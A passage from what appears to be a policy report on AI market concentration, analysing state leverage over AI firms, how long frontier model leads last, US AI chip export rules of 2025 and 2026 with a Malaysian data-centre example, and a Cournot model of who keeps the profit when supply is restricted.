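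ECAEF's main example is a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for firms with ties to hostile states. OpenAI soon signed an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed any "lawful purpose". Anthropic sued, and by late May the courts had issued conflicting rulings. ECAEF thinks the final verdict hardly matters, because every other developer has now seen what happens to a company that refuses.

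ECAEF thinks the most likely outcome is that "development remains nominally private; strategic control is effectively public". It contrasts this with China, where the law requires Communist Party committees in major firms and companies cannot appeal to independent courts. The US government relies on purchasing power and security designations. The two systems differ a great deal in ordinary times, but ECAEF expects them to produce much the same result whenever a government invokes national security.

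Restriction would give the government even more leverage over companies. If the imaginary developer that earns 20 under restriction would earn only 5 from older models without its licence, it would do better to accept any demand that cost it less than 15. In an open market, where the government could only withhold its own contracts, refusing might cost the same developer 1 or 2. Companies could move abroad to escape such demands, though ECAEF thinks few would try. If only two or three countries allowed frontier AI, they would have hardly anywhere to go.

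ECAEF extends the argument to other countries. In December 2025 nine states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a framework called Pax Silica to manage chips, computing power and frontier models as an alliance. Ordinary export controls limit what adversaries can buy, but Pax Silica also builds a supply chain that its members come to depend on. ECAEF believes this creates leverage over the members as well as over outsiders. On this view, the real winner is the state that can direct the companies as its instruments.

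The best reply is that a company can obey a government and still get rich. The Pentagon wanted a say over how it could use the models, and conceding this costs a company little money. OpenAI conceded, and its investors kept their claim on its profits. Anthropic refused, and that did not ruin it either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August, six months after Hegseth's announcement. That figure is revenue, not profit, and nobody knows what it would have been without the dispute.

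To win money as well as power, the state would have to take a share of the companies' earnings. ECAEF gives no example of a Western government doing so. In a 2026 Lawfare article, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former chief financial officer of the US intelligence community, list a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would put half of each frontier laboratory into public ownership, but it is only a proposal. China's government already holds stakes in leading AI firms.

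Some of ECAEF's own evidence also weakens its argument. Political groups backed by major AI companies have raised more than $125 million around the 2026 American elections, which suggests that the companies still expect to influence the government that has supposedly captured them. The European Union has delayed and softened parts of its AI Act, partly in response to American lobbying. ECAEF treats this as governments asserting themselves over private companies, but it looks at least as much like companies getting weaker rules.

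Even if ECAEF is right that the state controls the companies, people in excluded countries would be no better off. A company acting on its own would want to sell to a hospital in Kenya, but a government may have reasons to block the sale. State control would slightly weaken the profit claim, confirm the fusion claim, and make the accountability problem worse.

### Why AI may not be a natural monopoly

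The other objection is that developers can't sustain high profits because their rivals catch up too fast. The fullest version is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety and favour regulating AI's dangers. They argue against Narechania and Sitaraman, who want rules like those that govern railways and power companies.

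A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any way of splitting the output between two companies. AI seems to fit, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. Two companies that each train a model pay for training twice.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the duplicated cost has to be large compared with the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run its models for customers, and more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. A second company that repeated the training would add a cost of less than a tenth of that revenue. But the $1 billion leaves out most of the research behind the training, and they acknowledge that frontier companies lose money overall. Anthropic's recent spending on compute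 suggests that competing at the frontier now costs far more.

Their argument about followers is stronger. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. A model that cost $100 million to train would then cost $12.5 million two years later. The drop was steeper for DeepSeek. Within two years, the model beneath its R1 far outperformed GPT-4 at about a twentieth of the training cost. Doubling a model's performance also takes several powers of ten more compute, so a developer with a small fraction of the leader's budget may not be far behind. The leader can charge a high price only for the tasks that cheaper models can't yet do.

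Goldstein and Salib also doubt that having the most users protects a leader. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, but AI developers now improve their models mainly by training them on hard problems whose answers a computer can check. This requires well-designed problems rather than millions of customers. Google had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017, but two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, still overtook it.

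Goldstein and Salib imagine the year 2045 to show that a company's profits need not grow in step with its size. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their margins to about 1%, roughly that of an American grocery chain. Each earns $100 billion, about what Apple or Google earns now, though the world economy is some six times larger. They offer this as one possibility among many. They also describe the companies in it as immensely powerful, so critics who worry about power rather than money would still have reason for concern.

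### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI tracks which model scores highest on an index it calculates from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Turnover was also quick among the models that gave the best value for money. The OECD paper *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found that cheaper and better models replaced 30% of them every month. At that rate, a model keeps its place for a little over three months on average. Five or six developers took turns in the lead, with around ten close behind. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024.

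| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

However, these leads are measured by model, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI's o1 ended the lead of its o1-mini, so the company held first place for more than six months without a break. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook its o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro then overtook GPT-5. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically meaningful. The seven-week figure therefore overstates competition between companies. Two American companies held the six longest leads, and a regime centred on the United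 States would almost certainly license both.

Open-weight models matter more to the objection, because many of them come from companies that a regime might exclude. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The four-month lag equalled 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026 Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities, which are among those governments most want to restrict.

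These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade their performance.

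A lag in test scores can also matter less to customers than to researchers. Cloutier and colleagues think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. André and colleagues point out that many users don't need the best model and would rather pay a tenth as much for one that is good enough.

### Lost sales abroad

Restriction could also drive away the favoured companies' foreign customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that when Washington showed in June 2026 that it could cut off a model overnight, foreign governments and businesses learned that depending on American AI is risky. Within days the Chinese company Z.ai was advertising a new open-weight model as free of borders, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana was promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The national models of Singapore and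 the United Arab Emirates already build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If this continued, companies that wanted restriction for profit would have misjudged it badly.

Nobody trains a frontier model in a few days, so the announcements show competitors exploiting the order rather than responding to it with new products. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. These models' share of traffic rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to roughly 61% among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter may not represent the wider market, because its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and large businesses often buy directly from the developer. Traffic also doesn't measure revenue, because a cheap model can handle most of the requests and bring in little money. Any foreign sales that OpenAI and Anthropic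 lost were small compared with their revenue growth in 2026.

Whether limits on access hurt American companies depends largely on which countries join them. If the United States restricts access alone, a customer in Brazil can turn to a Chinese model, and American companies lose the sale. If China agreed to the same limits, that customer would have much less reason to leave an American supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser's warning applies to current American controls, but much less to the joint regime that some proposals call for.

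### What competition today can and can't prove

The best reply to the whole objection is that it describes a market that followers are free to enter. Goldstein and Salib's case depends on DeepSeek, Alibaba and others being able to train and publish models nearly as good as the leader's. Limits on chips, training or publishing weights would remove those competitors.

Evidence of fierce competition can therefore support the critics, because a company gains more from a rule that closes the market when its lead is harder to keep in an open one. Suppose low-cost followers hold the imaginary developer's profit to 11 today, rather than the 16 assumed earlier. If restriction removed the followers and the profit rose to 20, the restriction would account for 9 of that 20 rather than 4.

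A national champion would gain less from restriction if the remaining companies kept undercutting one another, which four or five American developers might well do even without Chinese competition. The profit might also go to companies that never train a frontier model. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, and say that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. The OECD says that when a developer gives its best model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models for security reasons, those partners gain an advantage over their own rivals.

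### The questions in dispute

The disagreements come down to five questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the next.

| Question | Where the views part | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Do present AI rules favour established companies? | Ferguson suspects a moat; Amodei would exempt smaller developers | What the rules cost a newcomer, whom they exempt, and how they treat foreign companies |
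| Who keeps the profit? | Critics say the licensed developers; Goldstein and Salib expect competition to pass most of it on, unless chip or cloud companies capture it | Prices and profits where governments have restricted supply before, as with nuclear technology and arms |
| Does the state command the company? | ECAEF says it increasingly does; Fried sees a contest; Stigler's theory has industry shaping the rules | Who gave way when a government and an AI company disagreed, and how easily each could replace the other |
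| Did anyone bring past licensed companies to account? | Defenders trust inspectors and licence conditions; critics in excluded countries doubt that these protect foreigners | What happened when chartered companies abused people who had no vote in the home state |
| Can courts and competition authorities check the companies now? | Narechania and Sitaraman think antitrust cases come too late; Goldstein and Salib think such tools would do more harm than good | Whether foreigners can bring a claim, and whether security exemptions block it |

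## How present AI rules treat established, new and foreign companies

American export controls distinguish between companies mainly by where they are headquartered, while domestic laws on AI developers distinguish between them mainly by size. An export control can therefore help every American company against foreign rivals without protecting established American companies from new ones.

### The American rule of November 2026

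The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, put a new rule on AI chips into force on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual notice and comment. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026), but they must comply in the meantime. The lack of a comment period before the rule took effect counts a little against the idea that the industry drafted it for itself, although companies can also lobby informally.

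A seller now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning buyers there might pass the chips on to China. Officials will decide each application individually. They will consider the country's own export controls and its cooperation with the bureau, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

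The seller needs no licence to ship to these five countries if the recipient or end user is an American company or a subsidiary of one. It only has to report such shipments to the bureau each month.

A separate control covers data centres in any foreign country and depends on who rents the computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China, or from about two dozen other places mostly under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measures the chips' combined maximum computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

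Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between linked sites, or by renting them to a middleman who trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't explain how it checks its customers, the government presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller clears up the doubt. American operators aren't exempt. An American cloud company would need a licence to rent 1,000 H200 chips in Japan to a Chinese customer, just as a Japanese company would.

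The rule's strongest advantage for established companies is in a less noticed part about chip designers. Most designers send their designs to a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. The manufacturer must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status, and the rule removes some of the other ways to overcome that presumption. Holland & Knight notes that designers from many countries, including Israel, can't become authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless they are already approved. A new Israeli chip company would have to win approved status, which some of its older competitors already have.

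### Two orders for one site in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one each order 2,000 H200 chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Each order comes to 32 million units of processing performance. The seller can ship the American company's chips at once and include them in its next monthly report. It has to apply for a licence to ship the Malaysian company's chips, then wait for a decision from officials in Washington, who may refuse.

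| What the company plans to do with its 2,000 chips | Malaysian company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Rent none of them to Chinese companies | Five-country licence | No licence, monthly report |
| Rent 700 to a Chinese company (11.2 million units) | Five-country licence | No licence, monthly report |
| Rent 800 to a Chinese company (12.8 million units) | Five-country licence and data-centre licence | Data-centre licence, monthly report |

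The Malaysian company would need the five-country licence even for a much smaller order, and even if all its customers were Malaysian hospitals, so the 12 million threshold does not cause its basic disadvantage. An older control would also require both companies to get a licence if a Chinese customer used more than half of the computing power.

If each chip rented for a hypothetical $2 an hour and ran day and night, a 90-day wait would cost the Malaysian company about $8.6 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because the company would not yet be paying to power the chips and might not yet have paid for them. But its first customers might sign with the American company next door and stay there.

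The exemption depends on a company's nationality, regardless of its size or age. An American start-up with one data centre in Johor gets it, while a large Japanese telecoms company building on the same site does not. This is weak evidence that restriction protects established companies, but good evidence that it favours the home country's companies.

The exemption also affects who earns the rental income more than who can use the chips. A Malaysian bank can still rent computing power in Johor from the American company. Katten's description suggests that the exemption applies when either the recipient or the end user is American. If so, the Malaysian company might also get chips without a licence by housing them for an American tenant, though it would then be more the tenant's landlord than its competitor.

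Officials have a reason to trust American buyers more, since they can prosecute an American parent company far more easily than a foreign one. The rule also followed reports that some chips sold to the company Megaspeed may have ended up in China. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude test of that risk, and the bureau already uses a finer one for the United Arab Emirates. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that most shipments there need a licence, which officials normally grant, but that a shipment needs none if its recipient and all its end users are on an approved list. The bureau could have created a similar list for reliable Malaysian companies.

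American companies' advantage in Malaysia may not last. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the president has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, though it is unclear whether this will become policy. The bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher export controls, which could hurt a law-abiding Malaysian company because other companies there broke the rules.

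### The rule that Washington never enforced

The November rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The older rule covered far more countries, but it would have given trusted foreign companies clearer rights and put limits on American ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, then made exceptions by country. Companies from the United States and 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Officials would normally refuse licences for China and the other embargoed countries. All other countries, including Malaysia, India, Brazil, Poland,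 Portugal and Switzerland, fell between these two groups.

A company could avoid many of the limits by gaining trusted status, which the rule called "validated end user". The universal version, open only to companies from the listed countries, let a company build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. The national version was also open to companies from the countries in between, but covered one country at a time. The table converts the rule's limits into H100 chips, counting each chip as 16,000 units.

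| Buyer | Limit under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Company from a listed country with universal status | No more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7% in any one country there |
| American company with universal status | The same limits, and no more than 50% outside the United States |
| Company with national status | About 267,000 chips per country by the end of 2026, rising to about 317,000 in 2027 |
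| Buyers without trusted status in a country that is not listed | A shared quota of about 49,000 chips for the whole country up to the end of 2027 |
| Small buyer | About 1,700 chips a year without a licence |

The government could double a country's shared quota if that country gave assurances about protecting the chips.

Under this rule, an American company with universal status and the equivalent of a million H100 chips worldwide, building on the same site in Johor at the end of 2026, could have placed up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia. A Malaysian company with national status could have had up to 267,000. The American company would have needed 3.8 million chips worldwide to match that. The Malaysian company would first have had to raise the money and pass a demanding review, but the 2025 rule did leave room for a large local competitor.

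The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately set the limits for national status about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing power it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. A company in Malaysia could have built a profitable cloud business under these limits, but it would have struggled to build a frontier model. The 2025 rule therefore comes closer than the November one to the regime that critics fear, in which companies outside a favoured group of countries can join the industry but not lead it.

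Trusted status would also have suited large companies better than small ones. A start-up with one data centre would have faced much the same application as an operator with fifty. Because the location limits were percentages of a company's chips, an American start-up with 10,000 chips could have put only 700 in Malaysia under universal status.

The 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless they were less capable than the best open-weight model. It exempted any model whose developer published the weights. Officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being.

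The treatment of closed models above the threshold depended heavily on the developer's nationality. An American company could have sent its weights to its own office in Singapore if the office met certain security standards. An Indian company that trained a similar model on chips made with American technology would have needed a licence to do the same, which the US government would normally have refused. The Indian company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing the weights, but that would have meant giving away the asset it wanted to sell.

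SIA (2025), the trade association of American chipmakers, opposed the rule, complaining that it put worldwide licensing and country quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products", whatever buyers wanted them for. Morrison Foerster writes that the government dropped the rule amid protests from industry and American allies. This fits the experts' worry, described earlier, that companies would use their influence to get weaker rules. Chipmakers opposed the rule because it would have lost them customers, but allied governments protested for their own reasons, so it is hard to say how much the companies' lobbying achieved.

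### Who gets the strongest models

The chip rules do not restrict most customers' access to finished models. The 2025 rule, for example, put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. The developer therefore normally decides who may use its best model.

In April 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos Preview model back from general sale because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company instead gave the model to organisations it chose, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners it named were all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

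The security reason is a good one, and foreigners also benefit. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, users in Brazil get the repair too. But a Brazilian bank that writes its own software doesn't get the help finding flaws that JPMorgan Chase gets. Anthropic also rents much of its computing power from two of the partners, Amazon and Google. Both run a large share of the world's software, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose them because of the rentals, but outsiders have no way to check when a company picks the members itself.

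OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relies more on applications than invitations. Security workers prove their identity, companies apply on behalf of their teams, and OpenAI's models refuse fewer security requests from those it accepts. A newcomer or a foreign company has a better chance under a published procedure than under a private list, if OpenAI applies the procedure evenly. In both schemes, rejected applicants cannot appeal to anyone independent.

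Governments can override a company's choice of customers. The American order of June 2026, which cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, applied whether or not Anthropic wanted to keep those customers. Either the company or Washington can therefore cut off a foreign user, while an American user mainly has to worry about the company.

### Entry into the American market

Ferguson's complaint about moats concerned domestic rules. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a weak example of such a moat because it is voluntary, so start-ups that haven't signed it can ignore it. However, the Accord includes a line about later writing its terms into law. If Congress did that without changes, newcomers would have to meet standards that six established companies had already accepted and adapted to.

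That would give the six an advantage, but its size would depend on the terms. A competent start-up can easily meet a duty to publish a safety policy. Having to wait for an outside body's approval before each release could hurt it badly, because a new model often leads for only a few weeks and a three-month review could last longer than that.

Laws that bind only large developers seem unlikely to protect established companies from new competitors. Illinois's SB 315 has a revenue threshold of $500 million. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company is not treated as small. Under such laws, established companies bear compliance costs that most of their challengers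 avoid. A revenue test also treats a foreign company like an American one with the same revenue.

The threshold could still hurt a company that grows past it. Suppose compliance costs a fixed $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion. This is the usual way that regulation favours large companies.

For frontier AI, however, both figures are tiny next to the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, about a thousand times the hypothetical annual compliance cost. An extra $10 million would hardly deter an investor who could fund a serious rival. Reporting and disclosure duties of this size can't be much of a barrier to entry at the frontier, though they could matter to smaller companies if legislators lowered the threshold.

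There are few hard figures on what compliance costs. Katten recommends that data-centre operators screen their customers' owners, obtain statements about how customers will use the chips, rewrite contracts to include audit rights, and track computing power customer by customer, but it doesn't estimate the cost. Holland & Knight calls the November rule "a significant new compliance burden". The tasks are real, though law firms have some reason to stress the burden because they sell help with it.

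These tasks are probably hardest for small operators abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that they will need to find a reliable way to measure computing power across their whole customer base, and perhaps to amend their contracts with customers, who may in turn have to amend contracts with their own customers. A company with one site in Jakarta can't spread that work over hundreds of data centres as Microsoft can. Operators abroad that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must also hold a licence, not just have applied for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue.

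### Lost sales in China and Huawei's gain

Restriction can also hurt the home country's leading companies by closing large markets to them, and the best evidence comes from Nvidia. In May 2025 it reported a $4.5 billion charge, mostly on chips it had designed for China and could no longer sell there after the US government imposed a licence requirement. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of those chips that quarter.

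Nvidia's total losses are harder to judge. The chips it designed for China had few other buyers, so those sales were hard to replace. But demand for its best chips exceeds supply, and a chip it may not sell in Shanghai can often go to a customer in Texas at a similar price. A ban costs a company much less while it is selling everything it can make.

The government has since reopened part of the market. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review, while the government also sought a share of the revenue. According to the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as much of a product as it ships to American customers. Sellers also have to certify that they won't divert production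 from American customers to fill Chinese orders. Nvidia gets some of its sales back, and its American customers, including the leading AI developers, keep priority for the chips.

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, gained from the same controls. Many Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's best chips have to buy Huawei's, so Huawei faces less competition at home than it would in an open market. The November rule protects Huawei further by making it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad. China's government also helped in 2025, when it reportedly told several large technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell them.

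Huawei can't yet turn this protection into large volumes, partly because of American controls on chipmaking equipment. So far it has gained captive customers who help it improve its chips and software, and who might not go back to Nvidia if the controls ended. Chinese model developers are left with scarcer and weaker chips, as Zhipu's reported delays suggest. Restriction can thus create a national champion in the country it targets while hurting that country's other companies.

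### Data that would settle the question

Licensing records would show whether the exemption for American buyers matters in practice. If officials approved almost every Malaysian application within two weeks, the Malaysian company in the example would face little more than extra paperwork. If they refused half of the applications or took a year to decide, the five-country licence would protect American cloud companies from competition, whether or not its authors intended that.

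The bureau will soon have most of the necessary information. Licence applications will record what Malaysian, Japanese and other foreign buyers ordered, how long they waited and whether they succeeded. The monthly reports will record what American buyers received in the same five countries without a licence. The bureau could publish totals by the buyer's nationality without naming companies. It planned similar disclosures under the 2025 rule, promising regular public updates on how much of each country's quota buyers had used.

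Approval rates alone could mislead, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. A better test would compare American companies' share of new AI computing power in Malaysia before November 2026 with their share a year or two later, and make the same comparison in a neighbouring country outside the rule, such as the Philippines. If the share rose sharply only in Malaysia, that would be strong evidence that the exemption had moved business to American companies.

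At home, researchers could ask companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold what they spend on compliance and whether it has delayed a release. They would probably learn more this way than by looking for developers that keep their revenue just under the threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it, because very few AI developers earn close to that amount.

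## Who keeps the extra profit when supply is restricted

The American exemption in Malaysia shifts sales from foreign cloud companies to American ones. A regime that removed sellers altogether would also raise the price for every customer. Economists have a standard way to work out who would gain and lose, but the figures below are illustrative because nobody has good measurements of how demand for frontier AI responds to price.

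### From eight sellers to three

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the basic model in 1838. Each company chooses how much to sell, and the price settles where buyers take all of it. Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and supplying one unit costs 20. A company that sells one more unit earns the price of that unit, but it also lowers the price of everything it was already selling. It stops expanding when

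P − q = 20

where P is the price and q is the company's own sales. With n equal companies, this gives

P = 20 + 80/(n + 1)

When a company's extra sales push the price down, every seller earns less per sale, and the company's share of that loss matches its share of the market. A company with a third of the market will thus hold back sooner than one with an eighth. Prices therefore rise as the number of sellers falls, even if the remaining ones never coordinate.

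| | Eight sellers | Three sellers | Three sellers and an open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 28.9 | 40 | 32 |
| Quantity sold | 71.1 | 60 | 68 |
| Industry profit | 632 | 1,200 | 816 |
| Buyers' surplus | 2,528 | 1,800 | 2,312 |

When five of the eight sellers leave, the companies gain 568 and buyers lose 728 in surplus, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. If 60% of buyers live abroad, home buyers lose 291 and foreign buyers lose 437. The home country gains 277, because its companies gain more than its own buyers lose. The world loses 160, because some people who would have paid more than the cost of 20 no longer buy.

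The home country gains 277 if all eight companies were its own, but restrictions would mostly exclude foreign companies. If the five that left were foreign, they would lose the 395 they used to earn, and the home country would gain 672. Foreigners would lose 832 in all, as buyers and owners.

The model leaves out safety, so defenders of restriction would weigh the dangers avoided against the world's loss of 160. It also leaves out the cost of training. If each company spent a fixed 32 on training, closing five companies would save 160 and cancel the world's loss. Buyers and people abroad would still be worse off.

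### How much an open-weight rival takes back

Suppose that customers can run an open-weight model for 32 a unit. The three companies can't charge more than that without losing their customers, so they charge 32 and sell 68 units. Industry profit falls from 1,200 to 816. The companies still earn 184 more than they did with eight sellers, but they have lost about two thirds of the extra profit. The open-weight model may hold the price down even if almost no one uses it, because it only has to be available.

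The better the open model, the lower that cap. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that open models lagged closed ones by four months, so open models compete closely for work that closed models could already do well last summer, such as summarising contracts. In cyber abilities, the lag was six to seven months by October. A bank searching its own software for flaws before attackers find them has much more reason to pay for the newest model, so the cap has little effect there.

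*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that new closed models and comparable open ones both limit how long a developer can keep its margins. Anthropic's sales growth suggests that many customers pay for the best model anyway. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in the first half of the year, but it made an operating loss that quarter.

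A ban on publishing new weights would weaken the cap, because the existing open models would age and customers would pay more to avoid them. If the cap rose from 32 to 36, industry profit would be 1,024 and the companies would keep about 70% of the extra profit. A cap of 40 would have no effect. Chip controls also weaken the cap, because anyone who runs an open-weight model has to buy or rent chips, and scarcer chips make that more expensive.

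### Where the profit goes now

So far, most of the visible profit has gone to chip companies. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. It therefore kept about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue. Nvidia attributes $107.6 billion of the revenue to data centres, and the largest cloud companies paid more than half of that.

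Strong demand and few good substitutes explain Nvidia's high profit margin better than export controls do. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the latest quarter. It was about 75% in the year to January 2025, before Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its China-only chips.

Part of the money goes to Nvidia's suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, reported a gross margin of about 56% for 2024, and its profits belong to its shareholders. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that long-term contracts for memory chips caused most of the latest increase, so memory makers may be taking a growing share.

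In the worked example, developers gain much less from restriction when a powerful chip supplier can charge them more. Suppose a single supplier adds a charge to the developers' unit cost of 20 and sets it at 40, the level that earns the supplier the most. With eight developers, the supplier earns 1,422 and the developers together earn 158. With three, the supplier earns 1,200 and the developers together earn 300. Restriction therefore raises the developers' combined profit by 142, a quarter of their gain without the supplier's charge, and lowers the supplier's earnings by 222.

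A chip monopolist would therefore prefer many developers to few, which fits the American chipmakers' opposition to the 2025 rule. If the supplier is one of the home country's own companies, the home country no longer gains either. Nvidia isn't a pure monopolist, since Google designs its own chips and AMD sells competing ones, so the real division of the extra profit is probably between the two versions of the example.

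Cloud companies' profits from AI are harder to judge because they seldom publish separate accounts for it. Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, a margin of 37%, according to its annual accounts, but most of that came from ordinary computing. AI developers' accounts show how much they pay cloud companies. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews based on leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $17.2 billion in 2025, about $1.32 for every dollar OpenAI received from its customers. Microsoft had to spend some of this on chips, buildings and power, so it was not all profit.

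OpenAI spent about $34 billion in total that year against $13 billion of revenue (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Anthropic is closer to breaking even. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue, and had an operating loss of $693 million (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*). Its net loss was much larger, at $80.7 billion, mostly because of a $72.4 billion accounting charge that arose when investors valued the company more highly.

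| Company and period | Revenue | Result | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net profit of $65.3 billion | No |
| Amazon's cloud business, 2024 | $107.6 billion | Operating profit of $39.8 billion | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Operating loss of $20.9 billion | Yes, but known from a leak |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Operating loss of $10.9 billion | No, from press reports of an investor presentation |
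| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Operating loss of $8.1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Operating loss of about $1.3 billion | No |

American rules require audited annual accounts in a company's listing documents but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. Anthropic's nine-month revenue comes from *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026), and OpenAI's third-quarter figures come from *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026).

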